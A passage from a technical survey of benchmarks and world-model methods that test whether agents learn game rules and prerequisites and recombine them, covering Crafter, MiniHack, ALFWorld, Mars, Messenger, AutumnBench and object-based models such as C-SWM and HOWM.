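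The transformer agent's reward of 67.42% is about 14.8 points per episode. Hafner's five human experts averaged 14.3 points in Crafter, but their score was 50.5%, nearly twice the agent's. The experts unlocked all 22 achievements at least occasionally and found a diamond in 12% of their games. The agent's higher reward and lower score suggest that it unlocks some achievements very reliably and others rarely.

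The number of training steps matters at least as much as the method. Matthews and colleagues trained an agent with memory on Craftax-Classic for 1 billion steps using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses no world model. The agent averaged about 90% of the maximum reward and reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting a diamond, which it did less consistently, and eating a grown plant, which it rarely did. The 2025 result shows that a world model helps an agent learn one technology tree from a thousandth of the data. That faster learning could come from learning the rules separately, which would also help with new combinations, but it could equally come from better memory for common situations, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

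On the full Craftax game, the agents tested in 2024 learned most of the basic achievements but made no progress in the harder categories, even with a billion steps. Ten billion steps barely helped. One of these agents learned a world model but used it only for curiosity, earning extra reward wherever the model predicted badly. It did no better than plain PPO.

More recent gains on the large game have come from better training tasks. Mitsides and colleagues raised the average return by 17% over their strongest baseline and achieved some success in late-game combat, where earlier methods had none. Their agent has no learned world model, and they use the game's own engine so that every training level follows consistent mechanics. Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, trained an agent for about 2 billion steps on skills that a language model had defined. On four sets of tasks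 it had not trained on, the agent matched or outperformed agents trained on the true rewards. These were new goals under old rules, so the result is evidence that the agent can reuse skills, and it leaves open whether the agent would cope with a different technology tree. (AGWM, the subject of a later section, also uses Craftax.)

### MiniHack

MiniHack is a toolkit for building environments, so there is no single MiniHack score. Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *MiniHack the Planet*, built it on NetHack, a dungeon game with more than 580 kinds of monster and 450 items. Researchers write a short description of a level, and NetHack's engine generates the level from it. The agent can receive the map as a grid of 21 × 79 symbols, as an image or as text, together with messages and its inventory. Movement tasks use only a few actions, while tasks involving objects use 75.

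Many of the ready-made tasks have prerequisites:

- In KeyRoom, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a staircase.
- In LavaCross, it must cross a river of lava. It can float over with a potion, a ring or boots, or freeze the lava with a wand or a horn.
- In the Wand of Death series, the agent needs the wand to kill a monster. It starts with the wand in the easiest version and has to find it in the harder ones.
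- Quest-Hard combines a maze, a lava river and a powerful monster that the agent must kill with the wand.

MiniHack's interface adds its own small prerequisites. To put on a ring, the agent chooses the command, then the ring, then a hand, and only certain keys work at each prompt. A measurement of which actions are applicable in MiniHack therefore includes responses to these prompts as well as actions in the game world, such as unlocking a door.

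For tests of generalisation in MiniHack, Samvelyan and colleagues recommend training on a limited number of random seeds and testing on other seeds or on the full range of levels. In their own main experiments, they train and test on the full range. In both setups, the position of the key may change between levels, but the rule that it opens the door stays the same.

In one experiment, the PAIRED algorithm trained an agent in 5 × 5 rooms where a second network placed walls, lava, monsters and locked doors. During training, the agent improved on a larger two-room level that had all these dangers and that it had never trained on. This tests out-of-distribution generalisation, but mostly to a new size and layout, because the second network could have put a monster, lava and a locked door in the same small room.

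A researcher could build a recombination test from MiniHack's existing levels by training an agent separately on lava levels, wand levels and mazes, then testing it on Quest-Hard, which combines those familiar rules in a way the agent has not seen. A failure would be evidence about recombination only if the agent had already mastered the parts. None of the agents tested in 2021 had done so, since no run made progress on LavaCross or the second-easiest wand task, even when trained on that same task. All the methods solved the small KeyRoom but none solved the large one, although both need the same key and door. These baselines are too old to support conclusions about today's agents, but the KeyRoom result shows that a larger room can defeat an agent even when the rules stay the same.

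MiniHack is less suited to rearranging the rules, because they are set in NetHack's engine and a level description only determines what is where. A designer can put lava in front of the goal, which changes what the agent needs to reach it, but can't make lava harmless or have a potion open doors without changing the engine.

### ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) pairs each household task it takes from ALFRED, a visual robot simulator, with a matching text game. The agent reads a list of the furniture in the room and a goal such as "put a hot mug on the coffee table", then types commands to go somewhere, take or put an object, open a cabinet, or heat, cool or clean something. Rules written in PDDL, a formal planning language, determine when each command works. A failed command returns "Nothing happens", without identifying the missing prerequisite. The agent succeeds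 only if it completes the whole goal, within 50 steps in the original experiments.

ALFWorld has six types of task. Its longest chains of steps are short compared with Crafter's. Heating and placing an object takes six steps, three of which are searches: the agent finds the object, picks it up, finds the microwave, heats the object, finds the destination and puts the object there.

ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets. The "seen" set has 140 tasks in rooms from training, with the objects moved around. The "unseen" set has 134 tasks in new rooms. All six task types appear in all three sets, and a microwave heats things in every kitchen. Shridhar and colleagues call the unseen set out-of-distribution, which is fair for its rooms and layouts but not for its rules. A goal may happen to pair an object and a destination in a new way. In one demonstration, the agent had to put a watch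 in a safe, which it had never had as a goal before. But the split does not reserve such pairs for testing, so the overall success rate can't show how agents handle them.

Success rates suggest that search matters more than prerequisites. The table shows results on the unseen set for BUTLER, an agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained by imitation, and ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The ReAct results come from *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5. BUTLER's figures are for text-only play, with a separate agent for each task type and the best of eight training runs.

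| Task type | Unseen tasks | BUTLER (%) | ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 24 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Clean and place | 31 | 74 | 67.7 |
| Heat and place | 23 | 83 | 43.5 |
| Cool and place | 21 | 91 | 33.3 |
| Examine in light | 18 | 39 | 55.6 |
| Pick two and place | 17 | 65 | 11.8 |

Cleaning, heating and cooling tasks each add a prerequisite to picking and placing, and neither agent did worse on them than on the plain pick-and-place task. The samples are small, and ReAct's prompt included a worked example of heating. Still, if prerequisites were the main difficulty, one would expect the agents to do worse on the tasks that add them. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Gharzeddine and Saab, 2026) also treats ALFWorld as a test of searching and recovering from mistakes, and uses TextCraft, a text game of Minecraft recipes, to test prerequisite chains.

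Current language models leave little room for improvement on ALFWorld. In 2023, ReAct with GPT-3.5 solved 43.3% of the unseen tasks, and Prasad and colleagues reached 71.6% by having the model break down any step it failed at. By 2026, Gharzeddine and Saab mainly compared methods on the small model gpt-4o-mini, because stronger setups approach the maximum score, where differences between methods disappear. (A later section covers the ALFWorld result of WALL-E 2.0, which gives a language model explicit rules.) A near-perfect success rate shows that an agent can search an unfamiliar kitchen and carry out a familiar routine there, but an agent with one fixed routine for each of the six task types would score the same.

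Whether the agent receives a list of the commands that currently work affects what a result means. Such a list gives the agent F(s) directly, so a success rate achieved with it doesn't show whether the agent knows which actions are possible. Shridhar and colleagues first trained their agents with the list. The agents overfitted without learning prerequisites, then failed completely in the visual simulator, where no list was available. The researchers switched to an agent that writes its own commands.

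ALFWorld's text game and visual simulator have slightly different rules. In the text game a large pot may fit into a small microwave, while in the simulator the object has to be small enough. An agent that trains on text and acts in the simulator therefore meets a prerequisite it has never encountered. When a single BUTLER agent handled all six task types, its success on unseen tasks fell from 35% in the text game to 26% in the simulator, even with perfect object recognition and navigation. The two environments also differ physically in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed to the new prerequisite alone. Most language-model agents play only the text game.

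### What a language model already knows

ALFWorld is a poor test of whether an agent built on a language model can learn requirements from experience and recombine them, because the model's pretraining text already describes many of them. That text says that people wash mugs in sinks and heat food in microwaves, so the model can clean a mug on its first attempt, with no prior data from the game. Keeping a task out of the training set doesn't remove this knowledge. Shridhar and colleagues wanted agents to use such knowledge, for example that a sink is useful for washing an apple and a refrigerator is not, which makes sense for building a household robot.

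Prompts often give the model more information about how to do the tasks. Prasad and colleagues include demonstrations of basic skills, such as how to heat an object correctly. A prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists the available skills in forms like "clean [object] with [object]". This shows that cleaning requires a second object, so the model only has to work out that the object is the sink.

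The same problem arises in Crafter, whose recipes resemble those of Minecraft. The agent in *AgentKit* receives written instructions for the game. Bornemann and colleagues go furthest by having a language model read the source code of Craftax-Classic and write down the prerequisites of each skill. An agent then practises for 100 million steps. It was the only agent in their comparison to craft iron tools and mine diamonds reliably. This is good evidence that correct prerequisites help an agent act, but not that an agent would have discovered them, because they came from the program that defines them.

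Prior knowledge affects measurements of prediction as well as task success. Suppose a language model serves as the world model and correctly predicts that a refrigerator will not heat a mug. It may have learned this from failed attempts in the game or from its earlier training on text. Testing the same model before it trains on the game gives a baseline, and only improvement over that baseline can count as learning from the game. Some of that improvement may come from learning the format of the game's replies, such as the phrase "Nothing happens", rather than its rules.

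Replacing familiar names with invented words removes some of the help a model gets from text it has read, although it may still recognise the pattern of a recipe. Random assignments, such as the effects of Craftax's potions, are a safer control because the model cannot have read what the red potion does in this episode. The most demanding control is to make the rules contradict common knowledge, so that the refrigerator cleans the mug and the sink does nothing. An agent that relies on what it has read will then keep going to the sink. The Mars benchmark applies this idea to a whole game by altering Crafter's rules.

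## Tests that change the rules themselves

### Altered rules in Mars

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) alters three parts of Crafter, separately and in combination. Terrain changes affect which materials lie near each other and where the agent can safely walk. Survival changes affect creatures and drinks, so cows may shoot arrows and zombies may be edible. Task-dependency changes affect what each tile yields, which tool the agent needs, and which materials a table or furnace requires. The 22 achievements stay the same, so *Mars* uses Crafter's scoring formula.

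One of the seven test worlds changes only the task dependencies:

| Item | How the agent gets it |
|---|---|
| Diamond | Mines a stone tile by hand |
| Wood | Mines grass by hand |
| Coal | Mines a diamond tile by hand |
| Table | Uses two diamonds |
| Wood pickaxe | Uses wood near a table |
| Iron | Mines a coal tile with a wood pickaxe |
| Iron pickaxe | Uses wood, coal and iron near a table |
| Furnace | Uses four iron |
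| Stone | Mines a tree with an iron pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | Uses wood and stone near a table and a furnace |
| Sapling | Mines an iron tile with a stone pickaxe (10% chance) |

The diamond, which comes last in Crafter, comes first here. The longest chain of items now runs from diamond to table, wood pickaxe, iron, iron pickaxe, stone, stone pickaxe and sapling. The sapling therefore has a compositional depth of seven, the same as the diamond in Crafter. (Planting it and eating the grown plant, which are separate achievements, add two more steps.)

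Random changes like these can easily create a cycle of requirements, which would make the game impossible. The generator therefore builds an and-or tree, in which a recipe needs all of its ingredients but an item with several sources needs only one of them. A depth-first search then checks that every achievement can be reached. For the stone pickaxe, it checks wood, stone, table and furnace, then whatever each of those requires, down to things the agent can collect by hand.

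Wood is flammable in the world shown in the table. Tang and colleagues describe a general rule that tools made of flammable material need a furnace as well as a table. Under that rule, the wood pickaxe would need a furnace, the furnace would need iron, and iron would need the wood pickaxe. The published recipe for the pickaxe avoids this deadlock by requiring only a table.

The agent must also be able to reach the materials for a recipe and have enough of them. Another program checks for items walled in by tiles that the agent can neither cross nor remove, and a simulation of the whole technology tree checks that the map supplies enough of everything. Skilled Crafter players also tried the seven worlds and, after five episodes of practice, earned rewards of 16 to 18, with 22 achievements available.

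### Learning a new world and transferring to it

Tang and colleagues trained a new DreamerV3 agent in each world for 1 million steps. They also took an agent trained only in ordinary Crafter and tested it in the altered worlds. The table gives their Crafter scores in percent, along with those of GPT-4 using ReAct, which received a text description of the screen.

| World | DreamerV3, retrained in this world | DreamerV3, trained only in Crafter | GPT-4 with ReAct |
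|---|---|---|---|
| Default (Crafter) | 14.2 | 14.2 | 8.0 |
| Terrain | 13.0 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Survival | 10.8 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Task dependencies | 12.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.9 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and task dependencies | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Survival and task dependencies | 15.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| All three | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The fall from 14.2% to 4.0% in the retrained agents reflects how hard each world is to learn rather than how well the agents generalise, because they practised under the same rules they faced in the test. The retrained agent did better in the world with new survival rules and task dependencies than in Crafter itself, probably because the altered world has a shallower technology tree. There, the agent can collect wood, stone and coal by hand, trees yield diamonds half the time, and the deepest items, the iron tools, have a depth of only four.

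Only the scores of the agent trained in Crafter measure transfer. That agent scored 3.4% in the world with new task dependencies, compared with 12.1% for an agent trained in that world. The gap is widest in the shallow world, at 2.3% against 15.9%, where the difficulty of the technology tree can't explain it.

The terrain result is a useful control because that world changes only where materials lie and keeps every recipe the same. The Crafter agent still lost more than half its score there, so an unfamiliar landscape alone can cause a large drop. In the world with all three changes, stepping into water also kills the agent, whereas in Crafter water only blocks its path. Early deaths may partly explain the 1.1% result.

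Even the clean comparison shows only that the complete DreamerV3 agent doesn't adapt within an episode. Mars doesn't measure whether the world model's predictions were any better than the agent's behaviour. Because the agent doesn't plan, it would keep following Crafter's recipes even if its model's predictions reflected the change. It had also trained on a single prerequisite graph, so it had no practice at working out a new one.

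### What GPT-4 gained from being told

The language-model results date from early 2024 and are weak evidence about current models, but the experimental design is still useful. GPT-4 answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter correctly, so it already knew a good deal about the game that no longer holds in the altered worlds. When Tang and colleagues put the correct rules in its prompt, its score with new survival rules and task dependencies rose from 1.3% to 9.2%. In ordinary Crafter, the same help raised its score from 8.0% to 11.6%. The gap between the two therefore shrank from 6.7 points to 2.4, which suggests that GPT-4 did worse in the altered world mainly because it didn't know the new rules, and less because it had trouble using them.

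In the world with new task dependencies, adding Crafter's ordinary rules to the prompt, which were wrong for that world, lowered the average reward from 5.0 to 1.8.

The researchers also tried to make GPT-4 find the rules itself. Their method, induction from reflection, prompts GPT-4 after each subgoal to write down what it has learned about the game, and saves the answers for later episodes. An agent using this method scored 6.9% in the task-dependency world, against 1.5% for a similar agent that saved successful plans but no rules. Saving plans alone can preserve mistakes about what worked. In one case, the agent set out to get wood from a tree, mined grass by accident, got wood, and stored "mine a tree" as the successful method.

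The list of induced rules was far from complete. With GPT-4 as the judge, at most 68% of the rules it contained were correct, and it covered at most 28% of the true ones. Task dependencies were the hardest kind to induce. The model never tried to mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe, because it assumed that this would fail, so it never collected the evidence that would have corrected it. When it did mine one by accident and received coal, it still recorded that mining a diamond yields a diamond. Better coverage would fix the first problem but not the second. (WALL-E 2.0, which a later section covers, also reports results on Mars.)

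### Rules that arrive as text

An agent that receives new rules as input has to learn how descriptions relate to events. The Messenger game tests this on a 10 × 10 grid with three characters, where one holds a message, one is the goal and one is an enemy. The player earns 0.5 points for reaching the message and 1 more for delivering it to the goal. If the player touches the enemy or reaches the goal without the message, it loses a point and the game ends. A short manual describes each character's role and movement in varied wording. For example, it may describe an airplane as a "jet" that flees or an "airliner" that approaches.

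The game's one prerequisite is always having the message before reaching the goal, but the character it applies to varies. Touching the mage may earn half a point in one game and end the next, so a model that ignores the manual can't predict what will happen.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, turned this into a graded test of recombination. They trained world models on about 101,000 recorded trajectories from 1,536 games and tested them on three sets of new games:

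- NewCombo puts together three characters that never shared a training game, but each keeps a familiar role and way of moving.
- NewAttr uses a familiar trio, but gives each character a role, a movement or both that it never had in training.
- NewAll uses an unfamiliar trio and also gives each member something new.

The proposed model, EMMA-LWM, matches text to characters in two steps. It first uses a character's identity as a query to find the sentence that mentions it, then adds that sentence's words about role and movement to its representation of the character. A standard transformer has access to the same sentences but no built-in step that keeps the characters' descriptions separate. For comparison, another model used ChatGPT to match sentences to characters, and an oracle version received correct descriptions already matched.

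The table gives two measures for each set. Reward precision is the fraction of predicted rewards and penalties in imagined rollouts that were correct. Return is a policy's average score in the real game, out of a maximum of 1.5. The policy learned from an expert's corrections to imagined rollouts and never practised in the test game.

| World model | Reward precision: NewCombo | NewAttr | NewAll | Return: NewCombo | NewAttr | NewAll |
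|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Standard transformer | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Matching by ChatGPT | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.82 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| EMMA-LWM | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Matching by oracle | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

NewCombo is a weak test of reading, since a policy can reach a return of 0.75 even with the model that gets no text. That model has learned that the mage is usually an enemy, which is still true in NewCombo. When the roles change, the same association causes the policy to incur penalties.

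Prediction accuracy and task success agree much better here than in AnyGoal, probably because mistaking an enemy for the message reverses the value of a plan, whereas many small errors in a block's position leave the best plan unchanged. The agreement still isn't complete. When the policies instead learned by copying an expert's plans, EMMA-LWM's return on NewAll was 0.44 with a near-optimal expert and 0.13 with a weaker one, although the world model and manual were the same.

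Giving each character its own layer of the input also makes the test much easier, because the models never have to separate objects in an image.

### LED-WM

EMMA-LWM's policies need an expert. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) removes that requirement with LED-WM, a version of DreamerV3 that learns by playing. Its encoder also matches sentences to characters, but the query it uses for matching includes a record of how the character has moved relative to the player, so it can match a character that keeps approaching to the sentence about something that chases. The encoder writes the matched text into the character's cell on the grid before the rest of the model processes the grid.

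LED-WM's policies averaged 1.31 on NewCombo, 1.15 on NewAttr and 1.16 on NewAll. EMMA-LWM's best averages under any training method were 1.18, 0.96 and 0.62. The improvement on NewAll, the hardest set, is large, but the encoder may not explain all of it. LED-WM trained on 10 million steps of its own play, while EMMA-LWM trained on recorded trajectories of at most 32 steps each, or about 3.2 million steps in total.

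A second experiment shows how much the variety of training games matters. In stage two of the original Messenger, every training game has one character that chases, one that flees and one that stands still. LED-WM won 96.6% of new games with this mixture, but only 51.6% of games with other mixtures, such as three chasers. The agent had seen each movement in training, and the manual described it correctly. But training included only one mixture, so it did little to teach the agent that the movements vary independently.

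Having a world model did not guarantee an advantage on this test. Nguyen and Lee cite a 95% success rate for EMMA, an earlier agent that reads the manual but learns no world model, when it trained on easier games first. Without that earlier training, its success rate was 45%. Dynalang, which has a world model but does not explicitly match sentences to characters, won almost no unseen games.

Nguyen and Lee tested LED-WM's predictions indirectly, reasoning that if its imagined rollouts of a new game were accurate, further practice in them should improve the policy. The policy improved only slightly, from 1.448 to 1.451 on the familiar mixture, where there was little room to improve, and from −0.11 to −0.01 in a harder stage with five characters. These results are weak evidence about the model, because small gains could equally come from a limited fine-tuning method.

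### New sequences under a known recipe

*CraftFactory* (Hou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) gives an agent a Minecraft recipe as a list of materials and the slots they belong in, and the agent must drag each material into place with a cursor. The test keeps some pairs of material and slot, and some sequences of drags, out of training, but the rules of crafting stay the same.

Four imitation-learning methods, none of which used a world model, succeeded in 2.5% to 5.2% of attempts at unseen two-step sequences and 0% to 0.9% of attempts at unseen sequences of three or more steps. But they also succeeded in only 7.2% to 11.5% of attempts at multi-step sequences like those in training. Most of the failures therefore come from difficulty recognising small icons and controlling the cursor, rather than from having to combine steps in new ways.

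### Rules the agent has to discover

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) presents a grid world in which objects transform each other according to production rules. Each task has its own set of rules, which the agent is not told. In one example, the agent must place a red circle next to a green circle, but the map has no red circle. Putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns them into a red circle. If the agent puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, the square disappears and the agent can no longer complete the task, because the map has no other purple square.

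The generator picks a goal and works backwards, choosing rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the inputs to those rules, and so on. At the start of an attempt, only the objects at the bottom of this tree are on the map. This guarantees that the task has a solution, whereas Mars has to check for one afterwards. The generator then adds distractor rules, such as the one with the yellow circle, that use up needed objects. What an agent has read about pyramids and circles does not help it solve these tasks. Tasks can have up to 18 rules, and the published sets contain one to three million tasks each.

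An agent can't safely learn these rules in a single attempt, since a wrong guess may make the task impossible. It therefore gets repeated attempts at the same task, with the objects in new positions and the rules unchanged, and has to remember what happened in earlier ones. The baseline agent has a recurrent memory but no world model. On the most varied set of tasks, its performance remained well below the maximum even after a trillion training steps.

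Nikulin and colleagues also report a large generalisation gap, but they held out types of goal, not rules. It would be easy to hold out rule sets instead, because the software can split its task collections into training and test sets. A random split would test new prerequisite trees drawn from the same generator. A stricter test would withhold from training every tree that contains a certain pair of rules.

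### Noticing that a rule has changed

An agent may also need to recognise that the rules it knows no longer apply. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests this in AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. The agent first explores a world with no reward and can restart it at will. It then faces one of three tasks: filling in a hidden part of a picture, reaching a target arrangement, or identifying when one rule changes. Warrier and colleagues call these environment-level queries because the answer depends on how the whole environment works, including things the agent may not have seen.

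In the change-detection task, the moment of change is the first step at which the observations become impossible under the original rules. A world model could find this step by comparing how surprising each new observation is with how uncertain its prediction was. But the agent must also do something that exposes the change. If mining stopped requiring a pickaxe, an agent that always carried one would never notice. A random agent exposed the change within 1,000 steps about 80% of the time on average, but never did in two of the worlds.

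An agent gets full credit for reporting a change on time or one step early, but none for reporting it earlier than that. The score falls slowly for late reports. Under the published formula, a report at twice the correct time scores 0.71, and an extremely late one scores about 0.2. An agent can therefore get a middling score by detecting the change long after it happens.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and tested five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human benchmark was higher than every model's score on all three kinds of task. This benchmark is the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores on each problem, and is meant to represent someone making an effort. Each model had only one attempt, so the comparison somewhat favours people.

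The difference in how people and models explored is more informative. People often restarted a world and repeated much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to check a suspected rule. Claude 4 Sonnet did not restart at all in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also tended to keep applying the rules they first inferred, even after recognising that new observations contradicted them. GPT-4 had done the same in Mars.

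Success on the planning task doesn't always require a world model. A random agent reached the target within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time on average, and in nine worlds it always did.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games without instructions, so the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

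After such a steep rise, the gap AutumnBench measured between people and 2025 models is probably out of date. However, ARC scores do not show whether the newer models used a world model. An agent that predicts the results of several moves and chooses the best could earn the same score as one that recognises a familiar type of puzzle and acts on that. The score also depends strongly on the setup around the model, as shown by the 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two results.

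Apart from the check on GPT-4's written rules in Mars, none of these tests separately measures whether an agent knows which actions are applicable.

| Test | What it changes | Does the agent receive the rule? | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, retrained agent | Nothing between training and test | No | Achievements unlocked |
| Mars, agent trained in Crafter | Terrain, survival rules, task dependencies | No | Achievements unlocked |
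| Mars, GPT-4 | The same, relative to what the model has read | In some runs | Achievements unlocked; in one method, accuracy of written rules |
| Messenger (three graded sets) | Groups of characters, their roles and movements | Yes, as text | Predictions and game score |
| CraftFactory | Pairs of material and slot, sequences of drags | Yes, as a recipe | Successful crafting |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Production rules in each task; types of goal in the published generalisation test | No | Success over repeated attempts |
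| AutumnBench, change detection | One rule, partway through the test | Only that some rule will change | How promptly the agent identifies the change |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The whole game, including its goal | No | Performance in the games |

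## World models built from objects and local causal links

If a world model treats the whole screen as one input, every new combination of objects is a new input. Nam and colleagues' condition for successful recombination requires training to cover each local rule but not each complete scene, which suggests building the model from smaller parts. Object-based models divide the scene into objects that affect each other in pairs. Causal models learn which variables influence which others, and some also learn when those influences apply.

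### One function for every pair of objects

Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, introduced an early and influential object-based model, C-SWM. Its encoder turns an image into K object vectors. One network produces K maps, each of which should highlight a single object, and another network turns each map into a vector z^k. Each object also has its own action a^k, which is zero unless the agent is moving that object. The model then predicts the next state as follows:

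e^(i,j) = f_edge(z^i, z^j)

Δz^j = f_node(z^j, a^j, Σ_{i≠j} e^(i,j))

next z^j = z^j + Δz^j

The function f_edge computes the effect of object i on object j. The model adds up the effects of all the other objects on j, and f_node combines this sum with j's vector and action to predict how j changes. This is a graph neural network, with objects as nodes and pairs of objects as edges.

All pairs share one f_edge and all objects share one f_node, so with five objects, each recorded step gives f_edge 20 ordered pairs to learn from. Because a sum works for any number of terms in any order, the same two functions apply to a set of objects that never appeared together. Suppose training paired red blocks with blue ones and blue with green, but never red with green. A model with a separate function for each pair would have an untrained function for red and green, whereas the shared function has already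 learned from other pairs that a block can't enter an occupied cell.

Whether that knowledge carries over depends on what the object vectors contain. If they contain only positions, a red and a green block give f_edge the same inputs as the pairs in training. If they also contain colour, the input is new, and the model must have learned that colour doesn't matter. The irrelevant flower in the crafting world posed the same difficulty, but for the whole scene rather than two objects. In C-SWM's block worlds, the vectors had two entries and turned out to represent position.

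C-SWM learns without reconstructing images. Let H be the average squared distance between the predicted object vectors and the encoder's vectors for the actual next state, and let H̃ be the same distance between a randomly chosen state and that next state. The training loss is

L = H + max(0, 1 − H̃).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second pushes different states apart, since otherwise the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving all states the same code.

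In the block worlds, a block can move one cell in a chosen direction, with the prerequisite that neither another block nor the edge is in the way. Kipf and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 episodes of 100 random actions and tested it on 10,000 new episodes. A prediction counted as a hit if it was closer to the true state's code than to the codes of a set of other states. The table gives the percentage of hits in the two-dimensional world.

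| Model | 1 step ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| C-SWM | 100 | 99.9 |
| No effects between objects | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| No separate object vectors | 54.5 | 24.1 |
| Trained by reconstructing images | 49.9 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary autoencoder world model | 98.7 | 6.5 |

The model without effects between objects can't detect whether a neighbouring cell is free, so it can't determine which moves are applicable. It still scores 99.9% one step ahead. With five blocks on a 5 × 5 grid, another block stops only about one random move in eight. A prediction with one block a cell out of place also usually counts as correct in the ranking, because it is still closer to the true state than to any other state in the set. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned F(s). Kipf and colleagues' plots of C-SWM's predicted moves are better evidence, because they show blocks staying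 put when another block is in the way.

These tests only rearranged the same blocks. In a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity, C-SWM also learned to track each body's position and velocity, but it predicted Atari games poorly. When predicting Pong ten steps ahead, it scored 5.3% with five object vectors and 11.5% with one, so dividing the scene into objects did not help there. Its encoder can't separate two identical objects, and its predictions don't allow for randomness.

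### Swapping objects should swap predictions

Zhao and colleagues designed a family of environments called Object Library to test new sets of objects directly. Each scene contains K of the library's N objects. Every object appears in training, but the test scenes use only new sets.

Their algebraic account begins with a permutation σ, which replaces objects in the library with one another, for example the blue block with the green one. A learned transition function T̂ is equivariant if, for every σ,

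T̂(σ·s′ | σ·s, σ·a) = T̂(s′ | s, a).

In an equivariant model, swapping the objects in the state and the action must swap them in the prediction and change nothing else. If moving the blue block left puts it beside the red one, then moving a green block left from the same place must put the green block beside the red one. Swaps can turn any scene of K objects into any other, so an equivariant model that has fully learned one scene also predicts correctly in the rest.

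Modelling objects in pairs could greatly reduce the training data needed. Choosing five objects from a library of 20 gives 15,504 possible scenes, and Zhao and colleagues trained on 100. But 100 random scenes contain almost all of the 190 possible pairs, so functions that work on pairs have to extrapolate much less.

The simplest equivariant model reserves a slot for each of the N objects in the library and lists the actions in the same order. This is accurate but takes a lot of computation, because the network computes effects for all N(N − 1) ordered pairs even if most of the objects are absent. Zhao and colleagues' model, HOWM, uses only about as many slots as there are objects in the scene. But it also has to match each action to the slot it controls, because its encoder, Slot Attention, outputs the objects in an arbitrary order that can change between images, while the actions follow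 the library's fixed order.

HOWM learns a matrix M of weights linking slots to library objects. Multiplying the list of actions by M sends each action to a slot, and a shared graph network then predicts the changes. During training, the pseudoinverse of M puts the slots back into library order so that the loss compares each object with itself. If this matching is correct, the small model provably gains the symmetry of the full library.

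The table shows how well the models predicted five steps ahead in new scenes with five objects each. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, in which a correct state ranked first counts 100, one ranked second counts 50, and so on.

| Model | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot per library object | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | Out of memory |
| HOWM | 92.3 | 84.2 | 75.1 | 81.8 |
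| Few slots, no learned matching | 99.9 | 43.7 | 32.2 | 29.4 |
| Single network, nothing shared | 61.8 | 55.0 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

A library of five allows only one set, so the first column involves no new combination. The model without learned matching shares functions between objects, as HOWM does, and scored 100 on its training scenes for every library size. But it had memorised which slot each action controlled in each of those scenes, and this failed in new ones. Sharing functions was not enough because the model could still apply the right effect to the wrong object.

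HOWM scored at least 98.5 when predicting one step ahead. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of its decline over five steps to the encoder, because if Slot Attention misses an object once, every later prediction is likely to be wrong. In a harder version, each object is a car that moves relative to the way it faces, so "right" means south for a car facing east. HOWM's five-step score was 84.3 with five cars in the library, 63.2 with ten and 65.3 with 20. The exact model stayed above 99. It ran out of memory at 30 objects under a limit of 10 gigabytes. That limit is small by current standards, so the exact model may be the better choice for modest libraries.

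The symmetry also assumes that objects follow the same rules after the model renames them. This assumption fails in the crafting world, where an agent that swaps its pickaxe for a flower can no longer mine. Zhao and colleagues note that their analysis covers a single class of objects and a fixed number per scene, and they did not use the model for planning.

### Attributes that select the rule

*Neurosymbolic Grounding for Compositional World Models* (Sehgal, Grayeli and colleagues, 2023) presents COSMOS, a world model that lets different kinds of object follow different rules. COSMOS describes each object with both a learned vector and symbols such as "red" and "circle". It uses the symbols to select which rule applies and the vectors to supply the details the rule requires.

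A prediction has four steps:

1. Segment Anything, a pretrained image-segmentation model, cuts the objects out of the image, and an encoder gives each one a vector S.
2. CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with words, selects each object's colour and shape from a fixed list. A separate calculation supplies its position.
3. An attention mechanism compares these symbols with learned codes for a set of rules. It picks a rule r, an object p to update, and another object c that influences it.
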